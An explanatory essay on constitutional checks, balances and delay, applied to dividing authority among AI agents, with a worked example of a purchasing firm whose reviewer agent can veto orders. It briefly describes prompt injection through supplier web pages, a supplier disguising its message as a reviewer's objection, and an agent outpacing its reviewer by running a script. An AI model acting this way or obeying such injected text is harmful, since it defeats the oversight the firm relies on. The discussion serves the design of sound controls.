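# Machine-speed AI agents and the role of delay in checks and balances

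## Separated powers, AI agents and how fast they act

Human constitutions divide power among branches that can block one another, and many of these checks work by slowing decisions down. Some designers now want to divide authority among AI agents in the same way, although software can act in seconds or far less. They need to work out which checks still work at that speed and what has to replace the others.

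### Separation of powers, and checks and balances

Separation of powers means giving different functions of government to different branches. In the usual three-way version, a legislature makes general rules, an executive carries them out and courts settle disputes about them. Checks and balances are the powers that branches hold over one another's work. In the United States, the president can veto a bill that Congress has passed, Congress can override the veto by a two-thirds vote in each chamber, and courts can refuse to apply a statute that conflicts with the Constitution.

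Separation of powers and checks and balances can each exist without the other, though people often speak of them as one idea. The two consuls of the Roman Republic held the same powers and could block each other, which is a check with no division of functions. Conversely, a government could have a legislature that only legislates and an executive that only executes, with no means for either to interfere with the other. An executive that abused its own function would then meet no resistance. Checks blur the division of functions a little, since a president who vetoes a bill is taking part in lawmaking.

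The difference matters for speed. Dividing functions adds no step to an action that falls wholly within one branch's remit. A check does add one, because another branch has to look at the action, and looking takes time. (Constitutions also use delay for its own sake, for instance to let tempers cool.)

### Why divide authority among AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. The idea predates language models. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, uses a 1995 definition by the computer scientists Wooldridge and Jennings, under which an agent acts on its own, responds to its surroundings, pursues goals and interacts with other agents. Today's agents mostly run on a large language model, a system that generates text, and they work in a loop. Sreenivasa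 (2026), in *Held While Waiting*, a study of agents on cloud platforms, calls each pass through the loop a step. In a step, the agent sends the conversation so far to the model, which either answers or requests a tool call, such as a database lookup. The result of the call is then added to the conversation.

An agent that plans, acts and then assesses the result has nobody to catch its mistakes. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, calls this the "Logic Monopoly" and proposes separate branches for legislation, execution and adjudication, with an independent check before any irreversible action. To support the diagnosis, Ruan cites other researchers' results from the Agent Security Bench, a test of how well agents withstand attack, in which mixed attacks succeeded 84.3% of the time on average across ten scenarios. This shows how easily an attacker can subvert one agent,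 but it is much weaker evidence that dividing the work among three agents would be safer, because an attack that works on one may work just as well on another that runs on the same model.

Ghoroghi gives a different reason. In a large building, agents from different vendors may act for tenants, owners and operators. Each agent may be safe by itself, but together they may cause a harm that none of them chose. Ghoroghi's remedy is rules that bind every agent and are harder to change than ordinary ones, plus a separate system that blocks forbidden commands before they reach the equipment.

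The proposals combine separation and checks in different proportions. In *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), agents write the operating rules, software carries them out and people judge, and each branch also constrains the other two. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) relies more on separation. Its agents propose actions "quickly but fallibly" and cannot edit the rules that decide whether those actions go ahead. But an agent can still submit false facts, and the rules will then be applied correctly to false information. The checker therefore has to collect the facts itself or have another component verify them, which can add time.

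Suppose a firm hands its purchasing to three AI agents. A rule-maker agent sets spending limits and keeps the list of approved suppliers. A buyer agent chooses what to order and from whom, then sends the orders. A reviewer agent reads each order and holds a veto, the power to stop an action that another branch has decided on. The division into three jobs is the separation of powers, and the veto is the check. The buyer sends ten orders a second, or 36,000 an hour.

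Agents that buy things already exist. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, describes software built on language models that searches for goods, negotiates over them and pays with little or no human involvement. Aldridge treats this as a separate wave from earlier high-frequency trading, and the two differ greatly in speed.

### How long one action takes

Ruan and Zhang write of agents "operating at machine speed". The phrase covers both trading programs, which act in much less than a millisecond, and language-model agents, which take about a million times longer.

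Trading programs are far quicker than that. Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025), the German exchange operator's account of its own system, gives 2,787 nanoseconds (under three millionths of a second) as the shortest possible time between a market-data message and a trader's response. For the most active products, about ten firms respond in less than 2,830 nanoseconds, within 43 nanoseconds of the minimum that the exchange's equipment allows. Maciejewski (2026), in *Packets, Transactions and Queues*, measured a program that receives data from the Chicago exchange CME and found that it updated its record of outstanding orders in about one microsecond, a millionth of a second. In *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026), the gaps between successive events on a share exchange cluster around 29 microseconds. This is roughly how long a message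 takes to go from the exchange to a trader and back, so more than thirty round trips fit into a millisecond. The trader's program needs only a few of those 29 microseconds to decide. About a quarter of events follow the previous one too quickly to be a reaction to it.

Ordinary software not tuned for trading is slower, taking milliseconds. Sreenivasa estimates that the code around each model call, which packs up the conversation and unpacks the reply, uses 5 to 40 milliseconds of computing time. A fixed rule that compares an order with a spending limit should take less than that, although looking up the supplier in a remote database would add network delay.

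A blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, records a transaction first and commits to it later. On the Solana network, computers take turns assembling blocks of transactions, and *Analyzing Solana's Blocks and Transactions* (2026) gives the target for each turn as 400 milliseconds. *Blockchain Communication Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the network commits to a transaction after 30 further blocks, which takes at least 12.4 seconds. Solana is moving to a new protocol, so that figure may change. Ethereum is slower. Jones (2026), in *Ethereum’s Four-Minute Finality Plan Could Cut Settlement Costs*, puts settlement at about 16 minutes and reports a proposal to cut it to four. During these delays, the network can still drop a transaction if its computers fail to agree, but a reviewer's objection has no effect unless somebody has written a veto into the software.

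For language-model agents, *Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026) supplies the arithmetic:

step time = φ + o/ρ + (n₁ℓ₁ + n₂ℓ₂ + …)

Here φ is the delay before the model's first token (a word or piece of a word), o is the number of tokens in the output and ρ is how many tokens the model writes per second. Each tool adds n × ℓ, where n is the number of times the agent uses it and ℓ is the time per use.

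Sreenivasa timed 3,549 steps of customer-service agents in September 2026. The median wait for the model was 2.74 seconds with one agent framework and 2.59 with another, and 90% of waits fell between 1.7 and 6.5 seconds. Each extra token of output added about 19 milliseconds to a fixed delay of about one second. The length of the conversation the model had to read made no difference between 5,000 and 10,000 tokens. A reviewer agent on such a model could therefore read a long rulebook with little added delay, but even a one-word verdict would take about a second. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, trained a small model to review each action before an agent takes it. It was substantially faster and more accurate than the strongest general-purpose models they tried in the same role.

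An agent's tools can take more time than its model. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), open models that wrote and ran code took about six or seven steps a minute. Tools accounted for between 54% and 73% of the time for every model in the study, so even an infinitely fast model would not have doubled the pace. Tool waits vary more in web browsing. *SPORK* (2026) reports a median wait of 1.19 seconds on one browsing test, but the slowest 5% of waits lasted 70 seconds or more.

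Faster hardware may not shorten the wait either. *Exstill* (2026) gives about two milliseconds per token for a small model on a graphics processor (GPU) serving a single conversation, roughly ten times the speed in Sreenivasa's data. But a model that reasons at length before it acts writes far more, and ten times as much text would cancel the gain in speed. In the eight episodes *Exstill* examines, reasoning made up 86% of the agent's tokens, and a turn of a thousand tokens takes two to three seconds.

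*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) summarises the classic thresholds for someone at a screen. A response within 0.1 seconds feels instant, one within a second preserves the train of thought, and after about ten seconds attention drifts. These thresholds describe how patiently people wait, but a reviewer also needs time to read and judge. Thirty seconds for a person to read an order, glance at the supplier's record and decide is an assumption, and probably a generous one. The paper also treats 20 seconds as a realistic response time for reasoning models with a lot to read, so a slow machine reviewer and a quick human one may take similar amounts of time.

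| Action | Time | Orders the buyer sends meanwhile | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading program, one exchange round trip | 29 microseconds | none | *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* |
| Ordinary code around a model call | 5–40 milliseconds | none | Sreenivasa |
| Solana, target time to assemble one block | 400 milliseconds | 4 | *Analyzing Solana's Blocks and Transactions* |
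| Language-model agent, median wait for the model | 2.7 seconds | 27 | Sreenivasa |
| Solana transaction, until the network commits | at least 12.4 seconds | 124 or more | *Blockchain Communication Vulnerabilities* |
| Person's review of one order | 30 seconds | 300 | assumption |
| Ethereum transaction, until settlement | about 16 minutes | 9,600 | Jones |

Trading programs can act before anyone can step in, and so can fixed software once it has its instructions. A language-model agent that takes one step at a time is about ten times as fast as a human reviewer, a large gap but far smaller than the one in trading. It has no built-in speed advantage over a reviewer agent that runs on a similar model. But the agent can also spend one step of a few seconds starting a script, which can send a thousand orders at the speed of ordinary software before the agent's next step begins.

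### Latency and throughput

A buyer that needs 2.7 seconds per step can still send ten orders a second if enough copies of it run at once. Latency is the time one decision takes, and throughput is the number of decisions a system can handle per unit of time. Running more copies raises throughput without shortening latency. Under Little's law, a rule from queueing theory, the number of decisions in progress equals the rate multiplied by the time each one takes. Sending ten orders a second would therefore take 27 copies of the buyer at one step per order (10 × 2.7), or 108 at four steps per order. Sreenivasa estimates that 1,000 simultaneous conversations need only 2 to 15 processor cores for the agents' ordinary code, because the agents spend nearly all their time waiting. This estimate excludes the computing needed to run the model.

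Solana shows the same thing at scale. The network carried about 3.66 billion transactions in March 2026, excluding its internal voting messages, according to *Transaction Costs and Speed in the Ethereum Ecosystem* (2026). That is roughly 1,370 a second. Each took at least 12.4 seconds to become firm, so about 17,000 must have been in progress at any moment.

The firm's reviewer can fail on either measure. If each check takes 1.6 seconds, a little less than the 1.7 seconds at the fast end of Sreenivasa's range, then after one minute the buyer has sent 600 orders and the reviewer has checked 37. The newest of the 563 orders still waiting will wait about fifteen minutes. This is a throughput problem, and sixteen reviewers working in parallel can just keep up. But each order still takes 1.6 seconds to check, so if a supplier ships a digital product within one second of receiving an order, the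 check finishes too late no matter how many reviewers there are. Preventing that requires a faster check or a later shipment.

Keeping up with the average rate of orders is also not enough, because orders arrive in bursts. Maciejewski fed real CME message times into a simulated program that needed 32 microseconds per message. The slowest 1% of messages took at least four to five times that long, including time in the queue. When the same number of messages arrived at random instead of in clusters, the delays were small. Deutsche Börse describes the same effect on its own system. During a burst, messages arrive faster than the exchange can process them, so a queue forms and traders need longer to place or cancel an order. Stopping an order therefore takes longest when there are the most orders to stop. Sixteen reviewers with no spare capacity would face the same delays every time the buyer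 sped up.

Adding capacity can slow each check. *Exstill* reports that when sixteen agents share a GPU, total output rises but each agent takes longer to finish a turn. A firm that ran its sixteen reviewers on one GPU might clear the queue and still make each review take longer.

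## What delay does in human constitutions

For the firm's reviewer agent, the less time spent on each order, the better. People who design constitutions, by contrast, have often wanted decisions to take longer. In a letter to James Madison in December 1787, Thomas Jefferson called the instability of American laws an immense evil. He proposed that every bill wait twelve months between its final drafting and the vote, with no changes to its wording. Passing a bill sooner would take two thirds of both houses. The United States never adopted the rule, but many constitutions contain something like it on a smaller scale.

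Delay helps only if something useful happens before it ends, and its defenders have had at least seven different things in mind.

| Purpose of the delay | What has to happen during it |
|---|---|
| Cooling passion | People who wanted the measure out of anger or fear calm down and reconsider |
| Letting information arrive | Facts that bear on the decision come to light |
| Letting affected people notice and organise | Those who would bear the cost hear of the measure and prepare a response |
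| Testing a coalition | The measure's supporters stay in agreement long enough to back it again |
| Changing officeholders | An election or the end of a term replaces some of the people deciding |
| Exposing self-dealing | Somebody discovers that representatives are serving themselves |
| Giving time to comply or leave | People change their plans, or move away, before the measure binds them |

A single delay often serves several of these purposes, but a length that suits one purpose may be useless for another. A month may be long enough for tempers to cool, but it is rarely long enough for voters to elect a new parliament.

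### Passion and information

The best-known defence of delay is *The Federalist 63*, published in March 1788 under the name Publius. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay shared that pen name when arguing for the new US Constitution, and scholars generally credit this essay to Madison. It defends the Senate, a small chamber with six-year terms whose agreement every federal law needs. Publius accepts that the community's settled view should prevail in the end, but argues that people sometimes demand measures they will soon regret, and that the Senate can then "suspend the blow" until they have thought again. He gives the example of Athens, which had no such body and whose citizens decreed hemlock for a man one day and statues of him the next.

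Publius lists two problems besides anger, the lure of an illicit gain and "artful misrepresentations" by men with a stake in the outcome. Anger tends to fade on its own, but a lie does damage until somebody finds out the truth and spreads it, so a delay meant to defeat lies has to last that long. Publius admits that a large country is harder to inflame than a small one but may stay misled for longer.

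In *The Federalist 73*, Hamilton defends the president's veto partly on similar grounds. The veto lets presidents protect their own powers against Congress, and it also guards against laws passed through "haste, inadvertence, or design". Hamilton reasons that mistakes are less likely to survive when more people examine a bill, from more varied positions. A vetoed bill goes back to Congress with the president's objections, so members have to reconsider it and vote again, even though they can override the veto.

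The U.S. Constitution gives the president ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign a bill or return it. If the president does neither, the bill becomes law, unless Congress has adjourned and so prevented its return. The ten days give the president time to read the bill and take advice. The deadline also limits the president, who cannot block a bill by ignoring it while Congress is in session.

Waiting for information is worthwhile only if a mistake would do more harm than the delay. *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking* (Parisi et al., 2004) treats a new law as an investment that lawmakers can postpone. Lawmakers cannot recover the effort they put into the law, and they do not know how well it will work.

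A much simpler case than their model gives the idea. Suppose a law costs 100 to introduce and is equally likely to bring benefits of 300 or of nothing. Passing it now is worth 50 on average, which is half of 300 minus the cost of 100. If a year's wait would reveal whether it works, lawmakers could pay the 100 only for a law worth having. With 30 of benefits lost during that year, waiting is worth 85, half of (300 − 30 − 100). In general, if p is the probability that the law works, K its cost and L the benefits lost by waiting, it is better to wait when

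(1 − p) × K > p × L

The left side is the average saving from not introducing a useless law, and the right side is the average loss from introducing a good one late. This assumes that lawmakers can find out whether a law is useful by waiting. Parisi and colleagues also consider cases where lawmakers learn something only once the law is in force, which weakens the case for waiting.

### Public notice

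South Korea's president must put a proposed constitutional amendment before the public for at least twenty days (Albert 2016, *Temporal Limitations in Constitutional Amendment*). Such notice periods give people who would be hurt by a measure a chance to hear of it and object. Similarly, before issuing most binding rules, US federal agencies must publish the proposal, let anyone affected comment, and respond adequately to the comments.

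One Friday evening in August 2007, with Congress in recess, a federal health official sent the states new standards that made it much harder for them to cover more children under a public insurance programme. Politicians have long believed that such timing helps them avoid public attention. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2009) tested this belief against twenty-five years of evidence and concluded that it is wrong or at least incomplete. Too many groups watch the agencies for a decision to stay hidden. But awkward timing can make it harder to monitor an agency and respond, which lets the agency influence which groups take part. If that is right, the value of a notice period depends on what people can do during it, and three weeks over Christmas are worth less than three weeks in a working month.

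### Lasting majorities and new officeholders

Each house of the Italian parliament must debate a constitutional amendment twice, at least three months apart, and approve it by an absolute majority the second time. A majority that formed around one event or one bargain between parties may have broken up by the second vote.

The British House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, can also test a government's majority by delaying its bills. The Lords lost their veto over most bills in 1911, and since 1949 they have been able to delay most bills that begin in the elected House of Commons for about a year. If the Commons passes the bill again in the next session, it can become law without the Lords' consent, so a government has to care enough about the bill to spend parliamentary time on it twice. The Lords can delay bills purely about taxes and public spending by only a month. They keep a full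 veto over any bill to extend a parliament beyond five years, because a majority in the Commons could otherwise postpone its own re-election.

Denmark, Norway and Sweden require an election between the proposal of a constitutional amendment and its ratification. As Albert explains, the parliament that proposes an amendment may not also ratify it, so voters can replace its members before the final vote. This delay has no fixed length and lasts until the election.

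Publius also relies on turnover. A Senate that wanted to set up a tyranny would also have to corrupt the state legislatures, which chose senators at the time and would otherwise send honest replacements as terms ended. This protects only against a scheme that takes longer than the terms of the people behind it.

Publius discusses self-dealing in the same essay. The people "can never wilfully betray their own interests", but their representatives may betray them, and the danger is greater when a single body holds all the legislative power. The main protection is requiring a second, dissimilar body to agree. Delay helps by giving that body, or the voters, time to discover what is going on. The Twenty-Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution deals with the most obvious case by delay alone. A change in congressional pay cannot take effect until voters have elected a new House of Representatives,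 so before the money arrives they can remove members who voted themselves a rise.

Herz-Roiphe and Grewal take this further in *Make Me Democratic, But Not Yet* (2015), which proposes "sunrise amendments", constitutional changes that take effect only after a substantial delay. Legislators who do not expect to be in office when a rule takes effect have less reason to shape it to suit themselves. Herz-Roiphe and Grewal acknowledge that the delay has a democratic drawback. Every constitution lets past decisions overrule a present majority, and a sunrise amendment makes this worse because it governs people who may have had no say in it.

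They also argue that lawmakers will accept a hard reform more readily if it takes effect later. Fagan (2016), in *Political Paralysis and Timing Rules*, replied that making the reform depend on a future condition, rather than a set date, can also win their support. For example, lawmakers could pass a carbon tax that applies only if average temperatures rise 1.2 degrees above pre-industrial levels. Those who expect that much warming could vote for the tax, and so could sceptics, who think it would never take effect.

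### Time to comply or leave

US agencies must usually publish a new rule at least thirty days before it takes effect. They have already made the decision by the time they publish, and the delay gives the people affected time to change their equipment or contracts, or to move their business elsewhere.

More notice does not always produce more preparation. Fagan and Khan, in *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules*, model a crisis, such as a flood, that may strike at an unknown time. Lawmakers announce a date t on which a protective measure will start. People then decide how much effort to put into precautions that make the measure work better, for example by moving to land behind a planned sea wall. If the cost of precautions rises with the square of the effort, the best level of effort is

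θ(t) = (1/r) × ∫ (u − v) e^(−rw) f(w) dw, taken over all times w later than t

Here f(w) describes how likely the crisis is to strike at time w, u − v is the yearly loss it would cause even with the measure in place, and r is the rate at which people discount the future. Only times after t count, because the precautions don't help if the crisis comes before the measure starts. A later start therefore gives people less reason to prepare. If the crisis is equally likely to strike at any time in the next ten years, moving the start from today to the end of year five cuts their effort by more than half.

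People in this model prepare as soon as they hear the announcement. Real people need time to sell a house or find another supplier, so a start date can also come too soon for them. The best notice period is long enough to prepare in, but not so long that preparing seems pointless.

### Timing rules

In *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions*, Gersen and Posner (2007) called these provisions timing rules and gave a common explanation for them. They defined timing rules as constitutional or legislative restrictions on the timing of laws and regulations. They begin with the point that the date of a law affects who benefits and who bears the burden. A government facing an election might, for instance, start a new benefit before the vote and leave the tax that funds it to the next government.

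They argue that timing rules do, and should, address both agency problems and deliberative pathologies. Agency problems (the term has nothing to do with AI agents) arise when people who act on behalf of others follow their own interests instead. Legislators can fail the public or one another in this way. Deliberative pathologies are failures in a group's decision-making, such as a rush to act after a shock. Most of the purposes in the table fit one category or the other. Cooling passion and waiting for information improve deliberation, while public notice, elections and the exposure of self-dealing keep representatives loyal. Time to comply fits neither very well, since it helps the people bound by a law without improving the law itself.

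Luppi and Parisi (2009), in *Optimal Timing of Legal Intervention*, responded to Gersen and Posner in the same journal. Parisi had earlier co-written a model of optimal timing, meaning when a given law would do the most good. Fagan and Khan write that most work on timing rules has treated the public's reaction as information for the next round of lawmaking. In their own model, people react before the law takes effect, so the start date changes how well the law works.

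The case for a fixed minimum wait, such as Jefferson's twelve months, depends on the problems that Gersen and Posner describe, because lawmakers who are panicking or have something to hide are the least likely to wait when they should. Models of optimal timing do not justify such a rule by themselves. If voters could trust lawmakers to choose the best moment for each law, a fixed wait could only make the timing worse.

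### Speed in the executive

The framers wanted only some parts of government to be slow. In *The Federalist 70*, Hamilton argues that a single president is better than a council because one person can act with more "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch". He thought that quick decisions in a legislature do harm more often than good, and that disagreement there can improve a law. But in his view, disagreement among the people carrying out a law only weakens it, and in wartime could endanger the country. Many later constitutions go further and give the executive special powers in an emergency.

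This arrangement depends on each branch working at a suitable pace. Scheuerman (2024), in *Time and the Separation of Powers*, argues that the traditional theory contains assumptions about time that "social acceleration" now upsets. In the 2004 book *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time*, Scheuerman described legislatures as looking to the future, making general rules for cases that have not yet arisen. Courts look back at what somebody did and what earlier courts decided, while the executive deals with the present.

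In *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed* (2002), Scheuerman divides acceleration into faster technology, faster change in jobs and organisations, and a faster daily life. When conditions change quickly, general rules go out of date sooner, and a legislature that spends two years writing one may find that the industry it regulates has already changed. Old cases also become a poorer guide for the courts. The executive is affected least, because it has always dealt with current situations. Legislators then find it easier to pass vague laws and leave the details to officials, so power shifts to the executive without anybody amending the constitution. This worries Scheuerman, who thinks that fundamental change should involve wide public participation and debate, both of which take time.

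Saward (2015) argues in *Agency, Design and 'Slow Democracy'* that this kind of argument is too sweeping. Speed alone doesn't determine how hard something is to govern. A state can often regulate quick investment decisions within its own borders, but governments have struggled for decades with ageing populations and global warming. Politicians also have some control over how urgent a matter seems. A mayor, for example, may promise immediate action in public and consult at length in private.

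Saward mainly argues that democracy has no natural speed, because people design its procedures. They can shield parliamentary committees from outside pressure, build in pauses for public comment or a pilot project, or hold a referendum in several stages. Scheuerman would probably accept much of this, since by Saward's account he wants to strengthen the ability of citizens and legislatures to deliberate, and resists the shift of power to the executive. They differ mostly over how strong that shift is, and neither measures it.

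Saward is right that a country can choose slow procedures. Keeping them effective is harder, because the people it wants to govern can also choose how fast they act. If an industry changes before a consultation ends, the government will have deliberated about outdated conditions.

### The case against delay

A right to delay can give a minority much of the power of a veto. *Limited Obstruction*, a study that applies a formal model to the US Senate, shows that even a modest right to delay gives its holder considerable influence over which bills pass, as long as lawmaking takes time and time is short. Suppose a majority has 100 days and 30 bills, each of which needs three days. It can pass them all with ten days to spare. If the minority adds five days to every bill, the majority can pass only twelve. The majority then has good reason to drop the bills the minority dislikes most in return for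 easier passage of the rest, even though the minority has blocked none of them outright.

Delay also favours whatever law is already in force. Hamilton saw this as an advantage, arguing in *The Federalist 73* that the benefit of stopping bad laws would far outweigh the harm of losing a few good ones. But Scheuerman traces a long line of complaints about the American amendment procedure, from suffragists, supporters of a ban on child labour and, more recently, the journalist Daniel Lazare, who called the result a "frozen constitution". Congress proposed a child labour amendment in 1924, but too few states ratified it. Congress restricted child labour through an ordinary law in 1938, by which time children who were ten in 1924 had become adults.

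That delay arose because so many bodies must agree to an amendment, namely two thirds of each house of Congress and then three quarters of the states. No waiting period caused it. As Albert points out, the US Constitution sets neither a minimum nor a maximum time for ratifying an amendment, and 24 of the 27 amendments took less than two years and three months on average.

Having no deadline also causes a problem, because an amendment can stay open for ratification long after its original supporters have died. The Twenty-Seventh Amendment, on congressional pay, took more than two hundred years to ratify. In 1861 Congress proposed an amendment to protect slavery, three states ratified it, and Albert suggests that it might still be open for ratification today. Australia avoids this by requiring voters to decide on an amendment between two and six months after parliament passes it, which still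 leaves time for a campaign.

Delay can allow the problem a measure is meant to solve to get worse. Fagan and Khan give the example of a failing bank. A government that delays a bailout may learn which of the bank's assets are worthless and how far the trouble would spread, but the bank may collapse first.

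## Which purposes of delay carry over to AI agents

Suppose that every branch of a government ran a million times faster, waiting periods shrank to match, and nothing else changed. The president's ten days with a bill would become 0.86 seconds, and Jefferson's twelve-month wait before a vote would become about half a minute, but each decision would still get as much reasoning as before.

The government loses nothing internally, since the president has still read the whole bill and taken advice on it. If voters, newspapers, banks and rivers had sped up too, nobody could tell the difference. The loss therefore comes from the branches moving faster than the people and things they deal with. A citizen cannot read a bill in half a minute, let alone find allies against it. A sea wall still takes years to build, so the legislature could amend the law behind it thousands of times before anybody learned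 whether the wall held.

Restoring longer waits would fix only part of this. A majority that used to pass 30 bills in 100 days would now pass about 300,000 a day. If each bill had to wait a full year, citizens would again have a year to read it, but they would have more than a hundred million bills to read in that time.

The firm's three purchasing agents are in much the same position. They can write a rule, place an order and review it within seconds, but the supplier's lorry takes days, the bank may not report a fraud until the next morning, and a court would need at least hours to order the firm to stop. *Exstill* describes a small, real example of the speed-up. A chip built to its design would generate tokens 43 times faster than a GPU, cutting a turn of reasoning to 57 milliseconds without shortening the reasoning. The speed of a customer-service conversation would then depend on how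 quickly the customer replied.

Speed has advantages too, because the outside world does not stop while an agent thinks. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) tests models on problems that keep moving, such as the falling blocks of Tetris. A model that thinks for longer may choose a better place for a block but have too little time left to move it there. A faster model could do the same thinking sooner, leaving more time to move the block.

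### Why an idle model does not cool down

People often calm down when they have to wait, but a language model does nothing between requests. Its answer depends on its trained weights, the text it receives and some randomness in the choice of words, and waiting changes none of these. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) distinguishes the time a model spends generating text from the time it spends on standby, when it exists in "temporal isolation". If an AI reviewer waits an hour and then receives exactly the same request, its verdict is no more likely to be right than if it had answered at once.

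A delay is useful only if something runs during it. *Don't Wait to Reply* (2026) proposes that an agent should think while the user is typing. Typing 20 words at 40 words a minute takes 30 seconds. At the speed Sreenivasa measured, a model would take about one second to start and could write about 1,500 tokens of reasoning in the remaining 29. Any improvement in the answer would come from that reasoning, and the agent could do just as much of it with nobody typing.

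For the same reason, elapsed time is a poor measure of how carefully an agent has considered something. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) notes that hardware and network delays often account for most of a model's response time, and suggests that the amount of computation may be more informative. People still tend to read a pause as a sign of thought. Tan and colleagues had 240 people work with an AI assistant whose answers were artificially timed to begin after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Those with the shortest wait rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful. People might therefore trust a reviewer agent more if it paused before each approval, even if it reviewed no more carefully.

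### Giving the model more computation

Agents have failings that resemble passion, in which something irrelevant takes over the decision. In anchoring, a number or answer that the model saw earlier pulls its later answers towards it. In a cascade, agents agree because other agents have agreed. Somebody can also manipulate an agent's input, for instance by hiding instructions in a supplier's web page. Waiting does not fix any of these failings, because the text that caused them is still there.

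More computation sometimes helps. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) had four small open models answer multiple-choice questions and then challenged every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The challenge contained no new information, and each model could write a reply before settling on a final answer. With at most 96 tokens for the reply, one model, Qwen3-4B, corrected 12% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8% of its right ones. Its accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. With up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% and abandoned 14%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. The median reply was 396 tokens, which would take eight to nine seconds at Sreenivasa's speed, including the start-up.

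Whether a second look is worthwhile depends on how good the first answers were. If a is the share of first answers that are right, c the share of wrong answers the model corrects and k the share of right answers it abandons, its accuracy changes by

(1 − a) × c − a × k

This is positive only when a is below c/(c + k). For Qwen3-4B with the longer replies, that break-even point was 76%, and the model's initial accuracy was 66%. Suppose the firm's reviewer already judges 95% of orders correctly and has the same two rates. Challenging all its verdicts would lower its accuracy by about 11 points, because it would change far more verdicts from right to wrong than from wrong to right. A model may abandon fewer correct answers when the task is easier. On a simpler set of questions, Qwen3-4B abandoned only 3.6% of its correct answers, and the break-even point rose to 93%, still below the reviewer's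 95%.

A firm would therefore want to challenge only the wrong verdicts. But *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) points out that recognising a wrong answer is a different task from predicting that a revision will improve it. In *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), telling models that their last answer was wrong and asking for another produced small, inconsistent gains. Some of those gains came from the hint itself, which reveals the answer to any yes-or-no question.

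Lee's questions have right answers that a model can often work out. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested judgement calls instead, using 30 short management scenarios and 12,350 calls to seven models. Each scenario came in two versions, one of which contained something irrelevant, such as an arbitrary number. In the anchoring scenarios, the number shifted answers towards it by an average of 16% of the answer scale. No model became reliably less biased as it reasoned for longer. Asking the models to restate every number before answering reduced anchoring in all five of these scenarios, but only by about a tenth, and the reduction could be due to chance.

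The study has only five scenarios for each bias, and Kraishan could not fully control how much the models reasoned. GPT-5.1 averaged fewer than 120 tokens at every limit Kraishan set, and no model averaged more than about 3,400 on any scenario. Other research is mixed. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites two studies in which reasoning models anchored less, one of them on price negotiations, and a third in which stronger models kept anchoring even when told to ignore the number. Extra reasoning may help the firm's buyer resist a supplier's opening price, but the firm should not rely on it.

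### Starting with a fresh context

Removing the text that skews a decision is a more direct remedy. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. Each model then received advice, supposedly from another model of known accuracy, and chose again. The main model, Gemma 3 12B, changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first choice and 32.5% of the time when it could not. The gap disappeared when the researchers attributed the first choice to a different model, so the effect depended on the answer being presented as the model's own.

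Hiding the first answer also has a drawback, because it may make a model change its mind for bad reasons. With its first answer hidden, Gemma reacted to opposing advice about 2.6 times as strongly as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, would justify. Even when the advice had a stated accuracy of 50%, no better than a coin toss, the model switched more often than not unless it had started out at least 77% confident. A dishonest supplier could easily sway such an agent by passing off its own message as a reviewer's objection.

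Models are also worse at catching mistakes in their own output than in someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) presented the same errors to models either as their own output or as someone else's. On average, the models missed 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct in someone else's. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4, one of the stronger models in the study, was 41.4%.

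This suggests handing the work to a new session that has no record of how it was produced. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. Song scored each review with F1, a measure that rewards finding real errors and penalises false alarms. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6%, while a second review in the original session scored 21.7%. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, too close to the fresh-session score to tell the two apart. So if the firm wants a second review, it should use a fresh session, but the results don't show that a fresh session beats one ordinary review. All the scores are low, and the fresh reviews missed nearly three quarters of the errors.

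Song also argues that the benefit of a fresh session has nothing to do with rest. People sometimes solve a problem after a break, an effect psychologists call incubation, but a new session has no memory of the old one, however much time has passed. Song also cites the poor result of the second review, but this is a much weaker argument because none of the reviews included a delay.

### Making the wait depend on work

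A rule could require an agent to do some work before it acts, instead of making it wait a set time. Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) compared these two kinds of rule on people in *Who Thinks First?*. They asked 398 participants, split into four groups, to write a short essay about the four-day working week. Two groups began with an AI assistant that offered guidance but would not write text for them. In the Engage-to-Unlock group, the assistant's writing mode became available once the draft contained a position and a supporting argument. In the time-matched group, it became available to each person after the same time as for somebody in the first group, whatever they had written. Of the other two groups, one had an ordinary chatbot from the start and the other had no AI. Everyone then looked for errors in eight AI-written passages without help.

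The timer often ran out before people had written a position and an argument. This happened to 38 of the 60 people who received the timed unlock before submitting their essays, and 16 of those 38 had written nothing. People in the Engage-to-Unlock group sent the assistant more messages (an average of 7.7, against 5.4) and finished the error-finding task faster (in 17.4 minutes, against 20.3). They were no more accurate, however, as both groups found and correctly classified about 44% of the flawed passages.

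Some of the difference in speed may also come from differences between the groups. The researchers recruited the time-matched group later instead of assigning people to the two groups at random, and a software fault prevented 14 of its 94 members from receiving their unlock.

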